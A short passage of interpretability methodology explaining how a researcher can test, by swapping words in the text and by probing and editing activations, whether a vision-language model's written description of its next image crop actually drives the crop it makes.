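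A match would not show why the model chose the crop. The model might choose each region afresh and write a sentence that happens to fit, or the sentence might guide the later crop, since the model's own text is part of its input. To distinguish these, the researcher can replace "house number" with "parked car" and rerun the model on the altered text from the beginning. If the second crop moves to the car, the written text is acting as the plan, but if it stays on the house number, the choice depends on something else, such as the question or the image.

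Once the model has written the sentence announcing its second crop, a probe for that crop may only be decoding the words, so the probe has to use activations from before the sentence begins. Editing those activations could change the sentence, the crop or both. If the sentence changes to "parked car" but the model still zooms in on the house number, the edited activations controlled what the model wrote about its next crop but not the crop itself.
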